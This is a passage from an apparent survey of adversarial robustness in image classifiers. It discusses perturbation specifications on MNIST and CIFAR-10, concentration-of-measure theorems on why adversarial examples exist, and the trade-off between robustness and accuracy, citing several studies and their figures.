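With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21 percent of digits and the researcher on 26 percent. With a budget of 0.4, those rates rose to 37 and 88 percent. Another version of the program, designed to change as few pixels as possible, succeeded on 55 percent, changing about 26 pixels on average. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 ordinary digits.

The team then checked whether classifiers agreed with people on the successful alterations. On digits with few changed pixels, an ordinary network agreed with people 80 percent of the time, while five robust models agreed between 27 and 58 percent of the time. For ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33 percent of the digits, and the network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. Training at a smaller budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since even budgets below 0.1 made a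 network more invariant than the ordinary one.

A certificate did not help either. One model is proven to return the original label for at least 87 percent of test digits under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at this budget, the model returned the original label 96 percent of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but some changes within the budget turn one digit into another, so the original label is no longer right.

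Tramèr and colleagues use a small example to explain how such an invariant model can score well on the test set. The first coordinate of each input is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the true label in 99 percent of the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is 99 percent accurate and withstands every ℓ∞ change below 1. But a change of just over ½ to the first coordinate reverses the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

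In MNIST, the number of bright pixels can serve as the second coordinate. It is a fairly good predictor of whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel do not change it much. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

By 2020, researchers had achieved strong robustness on only one image task, MNIST, so nobody could yet tell how much the conflict mattered for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came across the conflict while investigating why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled near 71 percent for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

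They first tested whether larger models and more data would be enough. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights, mostly on 5 to 100 million artificial images from generators of varying quality. Then they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and its training set:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. For artificial images of perfect quality, the fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Images of lower quality raise E.

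Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with N × D, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much. E remains no matter how much computation is used. A second fit estimates accuracy under attack as 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, where L is the loss. At L = 0.48, this gives the predicted ceiling of about 90 percent.

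The scaling laws also showed that the network behind an earlier record was too large for its training set. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size and beat it by about one percentage point. Their best network, which had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, scored 93.68 percent on clean images and 73.71 percent against AutoAttack, a record at the time. They estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed.

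A ceiling at infinite scale is an extrapolation, and its position depends on which formula is fitted. Another formula the team fitted has a floor of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87 percent. The team also found a likely cause, which strengthens the case for a ceiling.

Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, as did GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images. The three people gave the original label for about 64 percent of the images on average, and GPT-4 for 44 percent. If people labelled all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent, very close to the predicted ceiling.

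The team called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The benchmark counts these answers as errors because it scores each altered image by its original label. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

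The human study was small, and people did 25 percent worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions. They also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so some images were hard to begin with. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the 90.46 percent figure does not measure how people would do against attacks designed for them. Nobody labelled the 7,371 images on which the network kept the original label. The attack may have changed the class people would assign to some of these, in which case the benchmark counted excessive invariance as success.

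The bad specification also accounts for only part of the shortfall. Invalid images make up 28 percent of the network's failures. The other 1,902 are model errors, since the original label was still recoverable. The share due to the specification should grow as models improve, because the invalid images will remain when the other failures are gone.

### Do robust models sort images as people do?

People and robust networks sometimes make the same mistake. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether this means that the two divide images into classes in the same way. They took four ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and looked for images on which two of them disagreed. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until, for example, one classifier was confident that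 the picture showed a lion and the other that it showed a race car.

This produced 1,008 images. Each image went to ten of the sixty participants, who chose between the two labels. On the images made to target it, each classifier matched a person's choice between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice between 85.0 and 86.8 percent of the time.

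The average is about 50 percent by design, because the two classifiers always disagree about an image made for them and a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other. An individual classifier could still have scored much higher than the rest. In simulations where one classifier's outputs determined the human choices, that classifier scored over 85 percent. None of the four real classifiers scored far above the others.

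Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. On average they agreed with a participant 67.3 percent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because Reznik and colleagues chose the images to make robust classifiers disagree. They found no significant link between a classifier's robust accuracy and its agreement with people.

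This is consistent with the classifiers' measured robustness. Adversarial training at 4/255 constrains a classifier's answers only in a small cube around each training photograph, and the generated images could lie outside all of these cubes. Two models can therefore be equally robust near photographs but place their class boundaries differently elsewhere.

Other work also finds that these boundaries are partly specific to each network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for varied images that a network treats as equivalent. Robust training made the images easier for people to recognise, but they remained idiosyncratic. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) discusses attacks that change an image greatly without changing the model's label. In earlier tests at ImageNet scale, such images transferred between architectures much less well than ordinary adversarial examples.

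### Requiring several kinds of change at once

Adding more kinds of change to a perturbation set that is too narrow can make the robustness requirement impossible to meet, even when a model could meet each part of it separately. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

In their example, the true label is 1 or −1, and one strong coordinate usually equals the label. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak coordinates, each random with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98 percent of the time.

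An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 can move the mean of every weak coordinate from 0.02 to −0.02. This reverses the sign of their typical sum but hardly affects the strong coordinate, so a classifier should rely on the strong one. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. An ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong coordinate from 1 to −1 but can move the sum of the weak coordinates by only 2, so a classifier facing ℓ1 changes should rely on the weak ones.

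No classifier can withstand both attacks. If one attack reverses the weak coordinates of an input with label 1 and the other flips the strong coordinate of an input with label −1, both inputs end up with the strong coordinate pointing to 1 and the weak ones to −1, with the same probabilities. Any answer is right for one input and wrong for the other, so the error rates under the two attacks average at least 50 percent, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

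Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that real data are much more complex than these distributions, so the proofs do not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. Their experiments also showed losses, but smaller ones. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The second column compares two separate models, each tested against its own kind of change, and gives the lower score. One model could not be expected to do better than this against both kinds.

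| Data and allowed changes | Separate models | One model, either change | One model, mixtures of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 91.4 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

An attacker who mixes changes might use half the budget on a rotation and half on pixel noise. Mixing lowered accuracy on MNIST by another 21 points, so anyone who specifies two kinds of change has to say whether an attacker may combine them. Accuracy fell much further when training left out one kind of change. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ∞ changes scored 71.0 percent against them, but 8.7 percent when the attacker could choose a rotation and shift instead.

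Later training methods reduced the losses. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adapted a large CIFAR-10 network to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, ℓ2 changes of 0.5 and ℓ1 changes of 12. Its accuracy was 54.7 percent against ℓ∞ changes alone, the hardest type, and 53.3 percent against the worst of the three, so including the other two norms lowered accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the best accuracy against three norms was 29.1 percent.

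These figures depend heavily on the budgets. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the figure was 37.1 percent with the ℓ2 budget raised to 1.5. *S2O* (2026), a newer method that reduces correlations among a network's weights, raised this to 37.5 percent. With the ℓ2 budget back at 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget cut to 2/255, S2O reached 59.9 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for Jiang and Singh's method.

All these methods require a list of the changes in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of ImageNet attacks that models had not met in training, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) does not assume a complete list and updates a model as new kinds of attack appear, but the model can still fail on an attack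 that nobody has yet added.

### What a specification has to state

A usable specification lists the kinds of change, the budget for each, and whether they may be combined. It also defines which inputs the requirement covers, because robustness around test photographs does not imply robustness around the generated images that Reznik and colleagues used. Last, it defines the right answer after a change. If this is the original label, people have to check that the label still fits the attacked inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues ran this check at 8/255, a standard budget for CIFAR-10, and about 7 percent of the test set failed it.

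Such a narrow guarantee is often worthless against a real attacker, who can simply make some other change. Someone who uploads pictures to get past a filter has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of a photograph. But sometimes the input can't change by more than the limit. If an altimeter has a known maximum error, its possible readings at a given altitude form an interval, and a proof over that interval covers every reading the working instrument can produce.

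Training for a narrow set of changes can also help a little outside that set, though much too little to replace a guarantee. Jiang and Singh tested CIFAR-10 networks on six kinds of change, including fog, snow and elastic distortion. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes withstood all six on 19.1 percent of images, and one trained on several norms did so on 26.1 percent. A network designed for natural image corruptions, with no adversarial training, scored zero.

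A wider set of perturbations is not always safer. The MNIST certificate at 0.4 covers every change that a certificate at 0.1 would cover, but it also covers some that turn a digit into a different digit, and for those it guarantees the wrong answer.

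## What high dimension implies about robustness

The proof by small steps shows that a classifier with two answers must change its answer somewhere, but that place may be far from any input that occurs, though high dimension can bring it closer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a region that takes up even a modest share of the space lies close to almost every point, so a classifier that errs on a small part of the space may have an error near almost every input. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups proved versions of this for every classifier. Most of their theorems assume something about how the data are spread, and it is far from clear that photographs satisfy that assumption.

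### Concentration of measure

If you colour half of a circle of radius 1 red and extend the red part by 0.05 at each end, red covers 51.6 percent of the circle. A red hemisphere widened by 0.05 covers 52.5 percent of an ordinary sphere of the same radius, and more than 99.999 percent of one in 10,001 dimensions.

This happens because the squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1. With 10,001 coordinates, each one is typically about 0.01 from zero. If the red half consists of the points whose first coordinate is positive, a point lies outside the widened red region only when its first coordinate is below −0.05. That is five times the typical size, and only about three random points in ten million have such a first coordinate.

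Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It holds for smaller regions too. A round cap that covers 1 percent of this sphere covers 99.6 percent of it after widening by 0.05.

A classifier's errors need not form a round cap, but an isoperimetric inequality covers every other shape. The classical inequality states that, of all closed surfaces enclosing a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. Similarly, of all regions covering a given share of a high-dimensional sphere, a cap grows least when extended by a fixed distance in every direction. Errors in a cap are therefore as far from typical points as errors can be, so the size of the error region is enough to bound that distance, whatever the region's shape. The law of robustness, which concerns how large a model must be to be robust, also relies on isoperimetry.

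### A bound for classes spread over a sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, applied this to inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Their theorem uses two numbers for each class c:

- V_c is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. A class spread evenly over one thousandth of the sphere has V_c = 1,000.
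- f_c is the share of the sphere that the classifier labels c.

Suppose f_c is at most ½, and draw an input x at random from class c. Then, with probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

either the classifier mislabels x, or some point within ε of x, measured along the surface, gets a label other than c.

The proof starts with the region where the classifier gives other labels, which covers at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, expanding this region by ε leaves at most a fraction √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere uncovered. Only inputs in the uncovered part are safe, and the fraction of the class's inputs that lie there is at most V_c times this bound.

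For n = 10,001 and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −10,000 × 0.0025 / 2 = −12.5, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.0000023 V_c. The density limit then decides everything:

| V_c | Share of the class mislabelled or open to attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 99.9998 percent |
| 1,000 | at least 99.77 percent |
| 100,000 | at least 77 percent |
| 430,000 or more | no guarantee |

A classifier can be completely robust on classes beyond the limit. Suppose one class consists of the points whose first coordinate is above 0.05, and the other consists of the points whose first coordinate is below −0.05. Each class covers about three ten-millionths of the sphere, so V_c is roughly 3.5 million. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate labels every input correctly, and no change of up to 0.05 alters its answer.

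The theorem also applies to perfect classifiers, because it compares the classifier's answer on the changed input with the original input's label. If the true classes are the two halves of the sphere, nearly every point is close to the true boundary, so a small change can move it across and change both the correct label and the classifier's answer. Under the error-region definition that Diochnos and colleagues recommend, this is not a mistake, because the new answer is correct for the new input.

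Digital images lie in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. For ℓ2 changes, the corresponding bound is

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U_c is the highest density of the class in the cube. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from its own proof.) The dimension no longer appears, but the typical distance between two random points in the cube is about √(n/6), so a fixed ε becomes relatively smaller as n grows. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, which makes the typical distance 158. With ε = 10, the bound is about 1 − 10⁻¹³⁸ U_c.

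But densities in such a space can be just as extreme. If the brightness values of a class were spread evenly from 0 to 0.997 instead of from 0 to 1, U_c would be about 10¹⁹⁶, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The same formula holds for ℓ∞ changes, but the bound is much weaker. At the common budget of 8/255, it is negative even if U_c = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets do grow this slowly in the ℓ∞ norm, so a better proof would not help much. Their result therefore has little bearing on the ℓ∞ budgets in most benchmarks.

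### How a tiny error rate puts errors nearby

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses the task of telling apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Moving along the inner sphere never changes the true label, so a model that changes its answer there makes a real mistake.

The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD that stays on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

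Their theorem links the two facts. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least ½, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling the distance requires cutting the error rate to about one in a million. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were always close to this limit, so on this task a better architecture could help only by making fewer errors.

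The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Checking whether a point's distance from the origin exceeds 1.15 classifies every point correctly, even after any change smaller than 0.15. A simple network with quadratic units also learned a perfect rule when it had unlimited training data. With a million examples, its estimated error rate was under one in ten billion, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect rule allows, and it had adversarial examples.

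*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between training points to build a robust classifier for the same spheres. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails, because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to one another.

### Smooth generators and noisy classes

Photographs are not drawn uniformly from a sphere, so other researchers looked for weaker assumptions. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator, with Lipschitz constant L, produces each image from d normally distributed random numbers.

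If no label covers more than half of the images, then a change of size at most η alters the label with probability at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²).

For η = 2L, this is 83 percent. If L = 1 and a typical image has length √d, then 2L is 20 percent of the image's length when d = 100 and 2 percent when d = 10,000. The result is therefore alarming only if the generator is smooth and has many independent inputs.

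Under the same assumption, any two classifiers that rarely disagree can be fooled by some of the same small changes. If they disagree on a fraction δ of images, the probability that one small change fools both is at least the bound above minus 2δ. This could explain why, as Szegedy and colleagues observed, attacks made for one model can fool another.

Fawzi and colleagues used a generator with 100 inputs to compare the limit with the robustness of real networks. On CIFAR-10, a change of 10 percent of an image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of 0.2 percent fooled an adversarially trained network. On photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36 percent, and a change of 1.4 percent fooled the most robust network. The networks were therefore 25 to 50 times more fragile than this theorem requires, so something other than geometry must account for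 the difference.

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) unified these results under one condition, Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Under this condition, a class's distribution can be turned into another by moving its probability an average distance of at most σ√(2K), where K measures how much the two distributions differ and σ acts as the noise level of the class. Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and the outputs of smooth generators satisfy the inequality.

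For any classifier with error rate r on such a class, robust accuracy collapses once changes exceed the critical size

σ · √(2 ln(1/r)).

At twice the critical size, robust accuracy is no higher than the error rate r. With σ = 1, the critical size is 3.0 for an error rate of 1 percent and 5.3 for one in a million. Both are small compared with the distance between two random points from a Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions, which is typically 141. If r is zero, the critical size is infinite, and the theorem does not apply.

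Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ changes, in which the critical size is smaller by a factor of √n, but this version cannot hold for every classifier. On the same cloud, a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33 is wrong on 1 percent of inputs. Letting every coordinate move by 0.061 raises its error rate to only 1.2 percent, because only the first coordinate matters, whereas the formula implies an error rate of at least 99 percent. This counterexample does not affect the ℓ2 result.

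### Counting every possible image

Counting all possible images equally avoids assumptions about the data. Dai and Gifford (2021) did this in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, for images of n × n pixels with h colour channels of b bits each. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. If every label is in use, at most one class is not interesting.

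For any classifier and any c > 0, fewer than a share 2·exp(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every change to

2 + c · √h · n

colour values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, c = 1.63 makes this about 634 of the 150,528 values. So changing 0.4 percent of the values is enough to alter the label of more than 99 percent of the class. The proof links each image to every image that differs from it in one value, and uses an isoperimetric inequality for the resulting graph.

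This limit cannot be much lower, because a classifier that only checks whether an image is brighter than mid-grey comes within a constant factor of it. Such a classifier cannot recognise objects, but no classifier can be much more robust when all possible images are weighted equally.

Bit depth matters for ℓ2 changes because finer brightness steps let an attacker spread a change more thinly. Dai and Gifford's bound shows that, at 224 × 224 pixels and 8 bits per value, an ℓ2 change of about 6.3 is enough to move more than 99 percent of the images in an interesting class out of that class. With 16 bits, the figure falls to about 3.3. It stays at about 3.3 with unlimited bits, regardless of the number of pixels.

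Dai and Gifford argue that their theorem applies to people too. They imagine a person in a room who labels images on a screen, or leaves them unlabelled, while a computer ensures that a repeated image gets the same answer. If at least half of all possible images look like static and get no label, the labelled images form an interesting class, so small changes can turn most of them into unlabelled ones. To illustrate this, they overlay a line drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on random noise. The drawing changes few pixels, but anyone can see it.

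The argument is valid, but it implies little about human mistakes. In high dimension, most images in the labelled class are near its edge, and these are presumably so degraded that a person can barely recognise them. Photographs are a tiny fraction of the class and could all be far from the edge. A person who notices the parachute is also right to change the answer. Dai and Gifford sensibly conclude from this that a vision system aligned with people should respond to some small changes, as people do.

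### Networks with random weights

Another line of work fixes the input and draws the network at random. Researchers first proved that random fully connected networks have nearby adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended this to convolutional networks, which reuse a small set of weights across an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that a smaller change is enough, about 1/√n of the input's length, which is essentially the smallest possible. It also showed that a single gradient step finds such a change with probability at least 95 percent.

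Their argument makes the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues exact for these networks. The sign of the network's output decides between two labels. With high probability:

1. The output at the given input is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. The constants do not grow with the size of the image, but the length of a typical image grows as √n.

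The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from layer to layer, and smooth units, which excludes the popular ReLU. Its main limitation is that it assumes random weights. An untrained network's answers carry no information, so reversing one is not a meaningful mistake. The theorem also doesn't rule out that training makes the network robust. But it shows that a convolutional network is usually fragile before it has seen any data, so fragility need not come from the training images.

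### Do photographs meet the conditions?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the density assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around the images of each class and expressed its volume as e^(−λn). For the seed images, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the part of the cube that the classes occupied shrank rapidly as resolution increased.

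A class in such a small volume has an enormous density. With λ = 0.80, the cube theorem gives no guarantee for root-mean-square changes below about 0.50 per colour value, which is half the brightness range. Two random points in the cube differ by about 0.41 on the same measure. The attacks that fooled real networks typically needed changes of 0.01 or less.

The volumes are rough estimates. A class could have as few as 300 original photographs, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering them. Variants of so few photographs probably fill less space than the real class. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a huge factor for the theorem to be useful at the sizes that matter.

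If images lie on a surface with no volume, the density is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume. But the bound is still of little use, because with noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, the density of a very thin class is still about 10ⁿ, and the guarantee covers only changes of about 0.86 per value or more.

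Robustness should be easier to achieve when data has fewer underlying dimensions. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) fitted models with 1, 10 and 100 underlying dimensions to MNIST zeros and sixes, then attacked the best possible classifier for each model. Fooling the classifier on a sample digit took ℓ2 changes of 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. Even the smallest is larger than the change of about 4.5 that turned a 3 into a 5.

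Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that the images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072. They then started from random noise and followed the gradient to find inputs that an ordinary network labels with over 90 percent confidence. These inputs varied in about 3,060 dimensions. Much of that variety comes from the starting noise, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure the shape of the region of high-confidence inputs. It still shows that noise images all over the input space can be changed into images that the network confidently labels "cat".

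Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust networks had regions of far higher dimension than the natural classes. This is a correlation, but it suggests that networks lack robustness because of how they fill the space between the data, and the theorems do not require them to fill it that way.

For a more direct comparison on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary error region that contains 1 percent of the digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network mislabelled 0.7 percent of digits, but its errors were only 1.3 away. A network could therefore make as many errors as this one and still keep them much further from typical digits. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which estimated the concentration of real datasets from samples, likewise concludes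 that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Zhao calls the sphere bound a warning about geometry and thinks it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Dimension or complexity?

High-resolution classifiers are often easier to fool than low-resolution ones, which seems to support the geometric account. To separate resolution from content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that this multiplies the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier by b. Each image's ℓ2 norm also grows by a factor of b, so the change needed stays the same relative to the norm.

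Ordinary networks became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, even though the task had not become harder. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. The size of the changes they could withstand roughly doubled from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56, and again from 56 × 56 to 112 × 112. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

The team then compared 56 × 56 MNIST digits (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of photographs, which vary in more ways than digits and so have a lower peak density, making the bound stronger. That is plausible, but CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn, and we can't tell from trained networks how much of the gap would remain for an ideal classifier.

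Unlike enlarged digits, photographs gain detail at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 16 networks at each of four resolutions and measured how large a change it took to make a network mislabel 90 percent of the images it had labelled correctly. As resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network fell about sixfold on food photographs and more than twentyfold on AI-generated pictures.

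In ℓ2 norm, the change needed to fool the networks on food photographs rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. If the larger images had merely repeated pixels, the change needed to fool a network at its limit would have risen to about 12. So these networks became relatively easier to fool, as the concentration theorems predict, even though the images violated the theorems' assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks' design is responsible.

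### Which requirement the theorems rule out

Dai and Gifford's theorem limits how robust a classifier can be over all possible arrays of pixels. In every class except possibly the largest, a small change can give almost every image a different label, and this holds whatever we assume about natural data.

If robustness has to cover only natural images, whether it is possible depends on the data. If a class meets Dohmatob's condition, any classifier that makes errors on it has adversarial examples within a calculable distance. Nobody has shown that photographs meet such a condition with a noise level low enough to make that distance small, and the measurements of volume and dimension suggest that they do not. Thin classes could still be too close together for a robust classifier to separate, but measured distances between classes in standard image sets suggest that they are far enough apart.

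## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Networks trained to withstand attacks usually label fewer unchanged images correctly than ordinary networks do. To measure this loss, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 architecture at several ℓ∞ perturbation budgets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They also attacked each network at the budget used to train it.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
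|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 |

With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 92.20 percent, and accuracy under attack was below 1 percent at all three budgets. Leaving half the images in each training batch unchanged raised clean accuracy at the 8/255 budget to 84.72 percent but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.56 percent. Tsipras and colleagues argued that this trade-off may be unavoidable, even with unlimited data, and constructed a task in which it provably is.

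### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate equals the label 95 percent of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. Tramèr and Boneh's example of two conflicting attacks has the same structure.

With 10,000 weak coordinates and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 percent of the time.

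An adversary who can move every coordinate by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak coordinates from 0.03 to −0.03, and the sign of their average is then right only 0.13 percent of the time. The strong coordinate hardly moves, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95 percent with or without the attack. Without the attack, this robust classifier is almost five points less accurate than one that uses the average of the weak coordinates.

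No cleverer rule can avoid this loss. After the attack, the weak coordinates of an input with label 1 look exactly like those of an unchanged input with label −1. In about 5 percent of unchanged inputs, the strong coordinate points one way and the weak ones together point the other way, and the weak ones are right. Under attack, they disagree in about 95 percent of inputs, and the strong coordinate is right. When they disagree, a classifier that follows the strong coordinate instead of the weak ones gets 19 more attacked inputs right for every additional unchanged input it gets wrong.

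Tsipras and colleagues prove more generally that if the strong coordinate is right with probability p and the budget is at least 2η, any classifier's robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times its clean error rate. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy has at most 76 percent. Robustness and accuracy would not conflict if the strong coordinate were always right.

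They found signs of the same mechanism in linear classifiers that separate MNIST fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. This shows that real data contain weak, fragile features, but not that a good classifier for photographs has to rely on them.

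### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019) offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. A classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist but be more complex than the ones people train.

In his example, every coordinate equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 40,000 coordinates, their sum has a mean of 800 times the label and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is wrong for only about three inputs in 100,000. An adversary who can move each coordinate by ½ can move the sum by 20,000. Under this attack, every linear classifier fails on at least some fixed share of inputs, however many coordinates there are. But a slightly more complex classifier keeps all its accuracy by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding them, which undoes the attack.

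Rounding would not help in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Its weak coordinates can take any value, so a shifted value looks like one that could have occurred without a perturbation.

A robust classifier can also be far more complex than an accurate one. In Nakkiran's other construction, the label is a hard-to-compute function of a string of bits, but an additional coordinate of size ε reveals it, so a classifier can achieve perfect clean accuracy by reading that coordinate alone. An adversary with budget ε can erase the coordinate. A robust classifier then has to compute the function, which may take time exponential in the number of bits. Nakkiran concedes that functions this hard are unlikely to appear in nature.

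There is some evidence that capacity matters on MNIST. It comes from networks trained with TRADES, a method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into natural error, on inputs the classifier gets wrong without any change, and boundary error, on inputs it gets right but that an allowed change can push across a boundary. TRADES minimises

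L(f(x), y) + β · [ the maximum over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where the first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises answers that change. Raising β puts more weight on constancy.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a small and a larger MNIST network this way, with a budget of 0.1. When they raised β from 1 to 6, the small network's clean accuracy fell from 99.26 to 97.54 percent and its accuracy under attack from 96.60 to 93.68 percent. The larger network's clean accuracy stayed at about 99.6 percent, and its accuracy under attack rose from 98.10 to 98.73 percent. These results come from single training runs, but they fit Nakkiran's account well.

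### How far apart the classes are

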